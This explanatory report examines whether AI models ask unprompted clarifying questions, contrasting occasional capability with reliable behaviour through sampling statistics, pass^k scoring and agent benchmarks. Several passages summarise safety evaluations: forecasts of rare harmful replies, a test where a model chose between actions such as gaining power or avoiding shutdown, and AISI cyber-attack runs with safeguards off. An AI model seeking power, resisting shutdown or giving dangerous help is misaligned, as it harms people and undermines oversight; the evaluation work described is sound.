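# Whether AI models ask unprompted questions: occasional capability and reliable behaviour

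## What an unprompted question is, and two meanings of "can"

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. They power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. People often leave something out of their requests to these systems, and a human assistant might stop to ask about it. An unprompted question is one that a model asks a person when nobody has told it to ask questions.

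Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, made the VagueBench test set by removing information from complete requests that users had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications, can be reduced to "Help me work on this article". Suppose someone sends the short version to the same model twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model asks what kind of help the person wants. In the other, it guesses that the person wants better prose and rewrites the article.

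If a model has asked an unprompted question once, it can ask in the sense that it is capable of doing so. Someone who builds a product around the model and relies on it to ask when a request is incomplete uses "can" in a stronger sense, to mean that it will ask nearly every time. A model can be capable of asking and still fall far short of that standard. When Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,000 real requests to the commercial assistant, over half lacked critical information, and the models they tried asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

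### Why two runs differ

A model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

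Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the probability goes to openings that lead into a rewrite of the article and 10% to openings that lead into a question. The first few tokens drawn largely determine which one the model produces, because each token depends on all those before it, and a reply that begins "Here is a tighter version" seldom turns into a question. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, so the same request gives much the same reply every time, though a small change of wording can still change the outcome. Agents' replies vary for further reasons, since a search result or a failed test early in the task changes everything the model reads afterwards.

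A run is one complete attempt at a task, started afresh. The per-run rate, p, is the share of runs in a given situation in which a behaviour appears. If a model asks a question in 10 runs out of 100, the estimate of p is 0.10. The rate describes a particular combination of model, settings, instructions and request, and can change when any of them does.

Published rates of asking often average over several situations. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), agents worked on simulated office tasks and could call a tool to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. The sessions covered seven different tasks, so a 52% rate could come from a model that asks about half the time on every task, or from one that always asks on some tasks and never on others. Someone building on the second model could learn which tasks need a human check, but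 with the first they couldn't predict which runs would need one.

A behaviour that has appeared in at least one run is an occasional capability, even if it took thousands of runs to see it. Reliable behaviour appears in nearly every run where the situation calls for it, and seldom where it does not. The second condition matters because a model that opened every reply with a question would never fail to ask when it should, but most users would soon tire of it. Some benchmarks use a stricter standard for reliability, which is success in every one of several attempts.

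### Which questions count

A clarifying question seeks information that is missing from a request or unclear in it. Zhang and colleagues separate requests whose goal is unclear, such as "help me work on this text", which could mean translation or summary, from requests whose goal is clear but which lack a detail, such as a request for a laptop recommendation that gives no budget. A question asked out of curiosity seeks information the task does not need, as when an assistant that has finished editing an essay on wetlands asks how the writer came to care about them. A request for permission, such as "Shall I delete the old backups?", seeks the person's consent to something the agent has already decided it would do next.

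Some questions fit more than one category. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that when people asked clarifying questions, they mostly acted first and then asked whether the result was right, which language models did not do. Such a question is partly a request for clarification and partly a request for approval. The study also found that people did not commonly ask when wording was ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, as a way to keep the conversation short. Ambiguous wording alone is therefore a poor sign that a question is needed, and a fair test of asking needs requests that leave out something essential.

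A definition of an unprompted question also needs a rule about where in the reply the question comes. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write long answers, sorts replies to vague requests by whether the agent asks a question before or instead of giving a full answer, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the vagueness. Under this rule, "Would you like a shorter version?" at the end of a finished report does not count as asking. The reader can correct a stated assumption, but by then the agent may have spent a long time on the wrong report.

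### Four levels of prompting

Testers vary in how much they encourage a model to ask questions. At the lowest level, the tester says nothing about questions and gives the model only the request. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested six models this way on about 650 pairs of an image and an instruction. Each pair contained a flaw that the instruction did not mention. In a typical pair, the instruction is to turn off "the computer", but the image shows several.

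A tester can also provide a channel, meaning a tool or action for asking, without urging the model to use it. The search agents in *InteractComp* (2025) have three actions: search the web, put a yes-or-no question to a simulated user (a second language model that plays the person), or give a final answer. The next level is permission, where the tester tells the model that it may ask. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues added the words "you may ask the user a clarifying question", for cases where the model needed more information. At the highest level, the tester instructs the model to ask.

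A question is prompted if the model was instructed to ask. It is unprompted if the instructions don't mention questions, or if the model is only given a way to ask or permission to do so, because the model still chooses whether to ask. But even a way to ask is a hint, because a model that reads "interact" in a list of three actions has some reason to think questions are welcome. A rate of asking therefore means little unless we know which of these conditions the researchers measured it under.

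Yan and colleagues found that models pointed out hidden flaws far more often when required to ask a question. With no instruction about questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o pointed out the flaw in 35% of cases. Allowing it to ask raised its score by about 23 percentage points, and requiring it to ask raised the score above 96%. OpenAI's o3 went from 31% with no instruction to over 94% when required to ask. Newer models have replaced both, and the scores do not measure quite the same thing. With no instruction, any reply that pointed out the flaw earned credit, whether or not it was a question. Every pair also had a flaw, so a model lost nothing by asking every time, and the requirement to ask was itself a clue that something was wrong. Even after generous allowance for these problems, the gap is large.

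A model's questions still count as unprompted if a developer trained it to ask more often, because nobody instructs it to ask during the run itself. However, companies often place instructions before the user's first message, where the user cannot see them. If those instructions call for questions, the model's questions are prompted, even if they look spontaneous to the user.

### The objection that a model runs only when called

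In 2023 Jon Awbrey, who writes a blog on the theory of inquiry, publicly wondered whether a language model ever asks an original question on its own initiative. Joeri Sebrechts objected that a model "can ask questions, but only when prompted to," and does nothing between prompts. In *On Initiative 5*, Awbrey (2023) agreed that models work this way, but saw no reason why a program's background routines should not measure its uncertainty about possible questions. Awbrey had in mind entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The program could ask a question whenever entropy rose too high.

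Sebrechts was right about a bare model, but agents are a slightly more complicated case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. The harness takes the model through rounds of reasoning, acting and observing without a person to start each one, so a question may arrive long after the person last typed anything. Something still called the model. Sebrechts was using "prompted" to mean "set running", and in that sense no model output is unprompted, so the word stops being useful. A shop bell brings the assistant to the counter without telling the assistant to ask for the customer's shoe size. In this report, a question is unprompted if nobody told the model to ask.

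Awbrey was interested in questions that arise without any prior conversation. Such questions are much rarer, and experiments on clarifying questions provide little evidence about them.

### Luck and ability

If a model asks one good question once, was it able to, or was it just lucky? Philosophers have long disagreed about similar cases. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand dart throws, and hits it this time. On one view, success entails ability, so Susie was able to hit the bullseye. On the other, ability requires control, and Susie has almost no control. Anthony Kenny defended the second view in 1976, arguing that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime still lacks the ability to do so.

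Mandelkern uses probability to argue that ability depends on success rather than control. Most people would say there is a 0.1% chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm. If ability required control, they ought to say zero, because they are already certain that she lacks control. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that she will throw at all. The chance that she *will* hit drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she *can* stays at 0.1%, since it depends only on what happens if she tries.

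The same split applies to a model that may or may not ask:

P(useful question) = P(asks) × P(useful, given that it asks)

If a model asks a question in 5 runs out of 100 and 4 of the 5 questions are useful, then 80% of its questions are useful, but the user gets a useful one in only 4% of runs. A workflow that depends on these questions has to be planned around the 4%, even if people admire the model's questions because of the 80%.

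The two sides of the dispute about luck would describe the model's lucky run differently, but neither could infer from it that the model will ask next time. Mandelkern defends the success view only for specific abilities, the ability to do a thing on a particular occasion, and grants that a single bullseye does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports a related distinction by Alfred Mele. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a simple sense, but had no intentional ability to roll sixes.

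### A capability as what happens if the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply to machines one traditional view of ability, that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes flukes. A program that picked every token at random would eventually produce an apt question, but this would be no reason to credit it with the ability to ask one.

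"Tried" is in quotation marks because the proposal does not depend on any inner striving. An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of it. Under Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that does not. To test a clarifying question, an evaluator would add the missing detail to the request and see whether the question disappears, then reword the original request without adding anything and see whether the model still asks it. The evaluator discards the runs that contain no attempt and measures the success rate in the rest. The evaluator may also vary the conditions, including the prompt, to look for a set under which the model reliably succeeds.

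When Yan and colleagues required GPT-4o to ask a question, it nearly always asked about the real flaw. Assuming those questions would survive the rewording test, the model has the capability to ask in this sense. Runs in which nobody mentions questions and the model goes straight to an answer contain no attempt to ask, so they don't count. A model that never asked anything without an instruction would therefore still count as fully capable.

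An older version of this problem appears in philosophy, where Keith Lehrer described a person with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. The person would take one from the bowl if they chose to, but they are incapable of choosing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a successful counterexample to the simple "if they tried" analysis of ability. A model that never asks unless told to is different because an instruction does get it to try, but that doesn't help a user who does not know that an instruction is needed.

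The capability X could instead be defined as "asking when, and only when, something essential is missing". A silent run on a vague request might then count as a failed attempt, and the silent model would fail the test. But whether the run was an attempt depends on what the model did before answering, which varies. Yan and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering and scored it separately. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answers did so in only 17.7%. So it sometimes found the problem and left it out of the answer, but more often even the reasoning showed no trace of the problem. The new definition also treats a tendency as part of a capability. It seems cleaner to measure the tendency separately, and Harding and Sharadin themselves suggest reporting how often a model tries when that is what people care about.

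### Propensity

Such a tendency is usually called a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It also notes that the EU's AI Code of Practice suggests taking propensities into account.

A propensity also needs different mathematics, because there can be too much of it. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a a steepness, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

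P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

θ is the strength of the tendency. Success is likely when θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂, the paper's ideal band, and less likely outside them. The factor A scales the peak probability to 1. If θ stands for readiness to ask, "Help me work on this article" sets a lower limit, below which the model guesses what the user wants. A request that already contains everything the model needs sets an upper limit, above which the model asks unnecessary questions.

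That application is an extrapolation, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities and readiness to ask was not among them. The nearest was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one does not know about. The battery of 28 propensities from Romero and colleagues has no scale for asking questions either. For now, the working measure is how often a model asks when a request needs a question and how often it asks when a request does not. VagueBench compares the two directly. Its test set has 250 complete requests, each with two vaguer versions, and a model does well if it asks about the vague ones and answers the complete ones without asking.

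## Behaviour that appears once in a very large number of samples

If a model very rarely asks questions, a researcher who runs it enough times will still probably see it ask. To find how probable this is, start with the runs in which it stays silent. With a per-run rate of p, the chance of silence in one run is 1 − p. Runs that start afresh from the same request are independent, so the chance that all n are silent is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case the model asks at least once:

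P(at least one question in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of asking an unprompted question each time it receives a request, a researcher who does 500 runs has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one question (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The researcher can then truthfully report that the model asks unprompted questions, even though about 99% of users who send the request once won't see one.

A report that a model asked an unprompted question at least once in 500 runs is weak evidence about p, the probability that it asks in any given run. At least one question is almost certain whether p is 0.01 or 0.9, and there is a 39% chance of one even if p is 0.001. The number of runs with a question is much more informative, since 5 out of 500 gives an estimate of 0.01 for p and 450 out of 500 gives 0.9.

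The rate can also vary greatly between requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 random samples per query, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. If every query had carried the same risk, even one as low as 0.001, almost all would have produced a harmful reply by then, but 26% produced none. Which model looked safer also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query.

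### Forecasting what a small test misses

Nobody can test a model on the billions of queries it will receive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic's alignment team, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from a much smaller test. They begin with the elicitation probability, their term for the chance that a reply to a particular query shows the behaviour of interest. This is the per-run rate p for a single query. A query that triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 replies has an elicitation probability above zero, but it will almost always look harmless if a tester samples it only once.

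A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies and counting. If the target is an exact piece of text, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. Most of the experiments used the second method because it takes much less computation.

The next step is to rank the queries. In a test of 1,000, the highest elicitation probability shows roughly what the top 0.1% of queries reach, and the tenth highest shows what the top 1% reach. A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one from the top 0.001%, which the test is too small to contain. To extrapolate that far, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

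log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. It then sets S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that one query in n should exceed, and converts that score back into a probability.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. In a made-up example, the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so −log p shrinks from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. It would then shrink to about 2.67 at 10,000 queries, a probability of 1 in 460, and to about 1.78 at 100,000 queries, a probability of 1 in 60. A tester who had seen no probability higher than 1 in 10,000 would therefore expect one of about 1 in 60 among 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model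 behaviors*, a plain-language summary, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

The forecast also gives the chance of at least one occurrence when each of n queries receives one reply. This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

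The straight line is the weakest part of the argument. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Only the Gumbel family gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it by analogy with training, where a language model's average error falls along a power law as its developers use more computing power. They suggest that searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer. They offer this as an intuition, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

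The main test used 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

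Another experiment is closer to spontaneous behaviour because nobody was trying to trick the model. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different job descriptions and had it choose between two actions, one of which was undesirable because it involved, for example, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the undesirable choice across job descriptions were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can write freely.

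### Where the forecasts fail

The forecast rests on only ten scores, so an unusual test set can change the slope of the fitted line. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and they drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users may ask for things that no tester thought of.

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. A forecast made by extending a line through the ordinary scores will miss them if they differ in kind from the rest, and it will also be wrong if the tail curves. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested such forecasts on real user prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability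 that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In the original experiments, most forecasts had been too high, perhaps because a single generator produced all the queries for a given target, making them more alike than real ones.

A developer can estimate the rate of less rare behaviour without extrapolating. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers removed the old model's replies from recent conversations, had a new model write replacements, and counted the undesirable ones. The estimated rates typically differed from those after release by a factor of 1.5. However, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the at-least-once formula, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of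 appearing in a sample of one million.

Even at the low rates that Zhang and colleagues found, clarifying questions are much more common than behaviour that appears once in a very large number of samples, so an evaluator can count them directly. In any case, a forecast of the highest elicitation probability would identify the request most likely to draw a question, but someone who relies on the model to ask needs to know which requests are least likely to draw one.

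### Why safety evaluators look for a single success

The at-least-once figure matters to evaluators of dangerous capabilities because one successful attack can do the harm, and an attacker who fails can often try again. An evaluator who tests a model once and sees it fail might badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tries to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a model, including tools, better prompts, and generating several responses and choosing the best.

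AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated attack on a company network would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true rate is 0.3, an attacker has a 30% chance of success with one attempt and a 97% chance with ten, assuming that a failure doesn't hinder later attempts. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, but on a better-guarded network the first failure might prevent further attempts.

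By December, two newer models succeeded much more reliably on a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an attacker using either would rarely need a second attempt.

With clarifying questions, the harm comes from runs in which the model fails to ask. If one such run can ruin a project, a project manager has the same reason to worry about a single missed question as a safety evaluator has to worry about a single occurrence of harmful behaviour. Seeing the model ask in one run gives no reassurance that it will ask in others.

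### When one success is enough for the user

A rare success can also be enough for an ordinary user if there is a way to tell it from the failures. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system running a non-public Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

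In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Scott Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, gave two reasons for believing the proof, which he had not yet understood himself. It had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Neither reason depends on how many failed approaches the system tried first or how often it would find a proof if someone ran it again.

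If a user has a checker that recognizes correct answers, their chance of getting one is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. For example, if a model finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts, a user who checks 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting a valid proof. Software tests can check programs in a similar way, but they are less reliable because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

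No checker picks out the rare run in which a model asks a clarifying question, because the user sees only one run. If the model guesses what the user meant, the user can't tell that it would have asked in another run. The user could resend the request until a question appeared, but a user who suspected the request was incomplete would do better to complete it.

A developer could try to automate the search with software that generates 50 replies to each request in the background and shows the user a question if any reply contains one. If the model asks in 11% of runs on a vague request, at least one reply will almost certainly contain a question. But if it also asks needlessly in 1% of runs on a complete request, about 40% of complete requests will draw a question. Lean can reject a bad proof by examining it, but the software can't filter out needless questions as easily, because the need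 for a question often depends on what the user had in mind.

The developer could show a question only when several of the 50 replies contain one. On these figures, an average of 5.5 replies would contain a question when the request is vague and 0.5 when it is complete, so the developer could usually tell the two apart. This might well work, but it would cost up to fifty times as much and would fail on any vague request where the model almost never asks.

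### Near-zero and feasible tasks

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a common training method, which rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check, creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones. They sort tasks by a model's chance of success on a single attempt. Their "null set" contains tasks with a success probability below about 0.023, a threshold that comes from the at-least-once formula. A model with a success probability of 0.023 would have only a 5% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a model that does fail that many times probably has a lower probability of success. Their "feasible set" contains tasks with a probability of at least 0.125, or one success in eight attempts on average. They treat the tasks in between as transitional.

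The feasible set makes sense for tasks with a checker. At p = 0.125, eight attempts have a 66% chance of including a success, and the checker will find any success. A model that asked a needed question at the same rate would fail to ask it seven times out of eight, so "feasible" is a much lower standard than reliable behaviour.

The null set can mislead in the other direction, because a model that asks in 1% of runs belongs there even though it would almost certainly ask at least once in 500 runs. Wang and colleagues hold that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, but 128 attempts are far from exhaustive, since Angell and colleagues needed thousands to elicit some harmful replies. A model may also be in the null set only because it lacks the propensity to ask unprompted questions. It might ask nothing in 128 runs, yet ask in nearly all of them if told to.

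Training can enable a model to solve problems that it previously failed on every attempt. Wang and colleagues trained small open models on single steps in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five steps together. Of the problems that the models had never solved in 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became feasible, with an average success rate of 60%. This happens because the chances of success at each step multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), but if each succeeds 70% of the time, the chain succeeds about 17% of the time.

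Asking a useful question may also take several steps. The model has to notice that something is missing, judge that it matters, choose to ask instead of assuming, and word the question so that the answer helps. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the model would ask a useful question in about 6% of runs. At 80% per step, it would do so in 41% of runs, which is still too low to rely on. To reach 95%, each step would have to succeed almost 99% of the time.

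## τ-bench and the demand that every attempt succeed

Someone with a proof checker needs only one good attempt, but a company whose agent deals with customers needs nearly every attempt to be good, because each customer usually gets just one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is built around this requirement and tests agents on customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

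In each task, the agent has tools for reading and changing a database, such as the shop's record of 1,000 orders. It also has to follow a written policy, which says, for example, that a customer can exchange an order only after delivery. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis wants whichever saves the most money. The agent has to learn all of this from the conversation.

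When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer wanted, such as the amount saved. The agent can take any route to the right result. The check is fair only if each task has a single correct ending, so Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the tasks repeatedly and rewrote instructions that allowed more than one.

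GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models tested on τ-bench, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on an average run. Its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. The agent ran at temperature zero, so most of the variation probably came from the simulated customer, which worded the same request differently each time.

Agents have improved a great deal since those 2024 results, when GPT-4o completed 35.2% of the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. An audit later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. On the remaining 26, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 83.1% for the most consistent agent. Some of the rise from 54% to 83.1% therefore comes from removing the faulty tasks.

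### Two ways to score repeated runs

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. This suits programming because automatic tests can identify a program that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs succeed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, pass^k for that task is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

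A tester does not know p and has to estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of those picks that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in three runs out of four, and k is 2. There are six ways to pick two runs, and three of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. No pick contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1. The tester calculates each measure for every task and averages it across tasks.

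The simpler estimate, which raises the observed success rate c/n to the power k, overstates pass^k on average. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 0.5, and so a true pass^2 of 0.25, is run twice. A quarter of the time both runs succeed, and (c/n)² is 1. Half the time only one succeeds, which gives 0.25, and a quarter of the time neither does, which gives 0. The average is 0.375. The formula above gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25, the true value.

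Requiring every attempt to succeed lowers scores sharply. A model that succeeds in 90% of runs has a pass^8 of only 0.43 (0.9⁸), and it would need to succeed in almost 99% of runs to reach a pass^8 of 0.9. Scores for different values of k are not comparable, since pass^20 is a stricter standard than pass^8.

The names pass@k and pass^k differ by a single character, and even specialists mix them up. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives GPT-4o's result on the shop tasks as 25% "pass@8". Read literally, that would mean GPT-4o solved only 25% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, which is impossible for a model that succeeds in 61% of single runs.

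### Two models with the same average

Two models can both succeed in 50% of runs but score very differently on pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed. A model that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 0.5, while a model with a 50% chance on every task scores 0.004. The second model scores higher on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, with 0.996 compared to 0.5 for the first.

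If a thousand customers each bring a different problem, each model will fail to solve about 500 of them, and pass^k doesn't change that estimate. The difference between the models still matters because, as with average rates of asking, a company can learn in advance which tasks need a human check only if it uses the steady model.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25% in 2024. It would have been about 2% if the model had had the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, and 61.2% if it had always succeeded on the same tasks and always failed on the rest. The actual figure means that GPT-4o could do a fair number of tasks dependably and was erratic on many others.

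Thinkingbox, a larger benchmark from Microsoft, shows how much current models differ in this respect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two companies' internal help desks. As in τ-bench, a program checks the records the agent leaves behind. The opening request may leave out something the agent needs, such as a booking reference, and the simulated user supplies it only if the agent asks.

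Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of all runs. It passed 128 tasks (25%) all 20 times and failed 45 every time. On the remaining 334, about two-thirds of the benchmark, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

| Model | Runs that succeeded (pass@1) | Tasks passed all 20 times (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
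| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% |

The figures for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 come from Microsoft, and the rest from Li and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one percentage point apart on average, yet Opus 5 succeeded on every run for almost twice as many tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 closely resemble the imaginary pair. Kimi-K2.6 solved 84% of the tasks at least once, against 70% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was over four times as likely to solve a task on every run. The match between their averages may be partly luck, since Li and colleagues later reported an average of 32.1% for Opus 4.6.

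A newer model is not always a better one on these tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, fewer than the older GPT-5.4.

### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates leave out most of what engineers mean by reliability. They draw on standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

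The four consistency metrics compare repeated runs of one task to see whether the agent gets the same result, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. The three robustness metrics measure how well the success rate holds up when tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, and when someone rewords the instruction. The three predictability metrics test the confidence rating an agent gives after finishing. One checks whether the ratings match the success rate overall, another checks whether successes get higher ratings than failures, and the last combines the two. The two safety metrics record how often an agent breaks the rules and how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

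They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

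Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The 15 models in the study do not include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer. Opus 5's results on Thinkingbox are some evidence that a recent model can be much more dependable, at least on structured business tasks.

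### Objections to the reliability scores

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the scores work. For each task, outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed, 1 if all runs fail, and close to 0 if they split almost evenly. (An earlier version contained a mistake that gave 0 to every task with mixed results; the team corrected it after readers pointed it out.) Rabanser and colleagues treat consistent failure as consistent because they want to measure reliability separately from ability.

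That choice gives weak agents high scores. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The agent with the best overall reliability succeeds 74.6% of the time and scores 0.83. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. When a poor agent starts at 0.69, a good one has little room to improve on it, so a flat trend is less surprising than it looks. Pass^k avoids this problem because a task that always fails scores zero.

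The consistency score is still informative alongside a success rate. The airline agent that succeeds in 83.1% of runs has an outcome consistency of 0.77. With five runs on each of 26 tasks, those figures imply that even this strong agent had mixed results on seven to nine tasks, about a third of a small, clean set.

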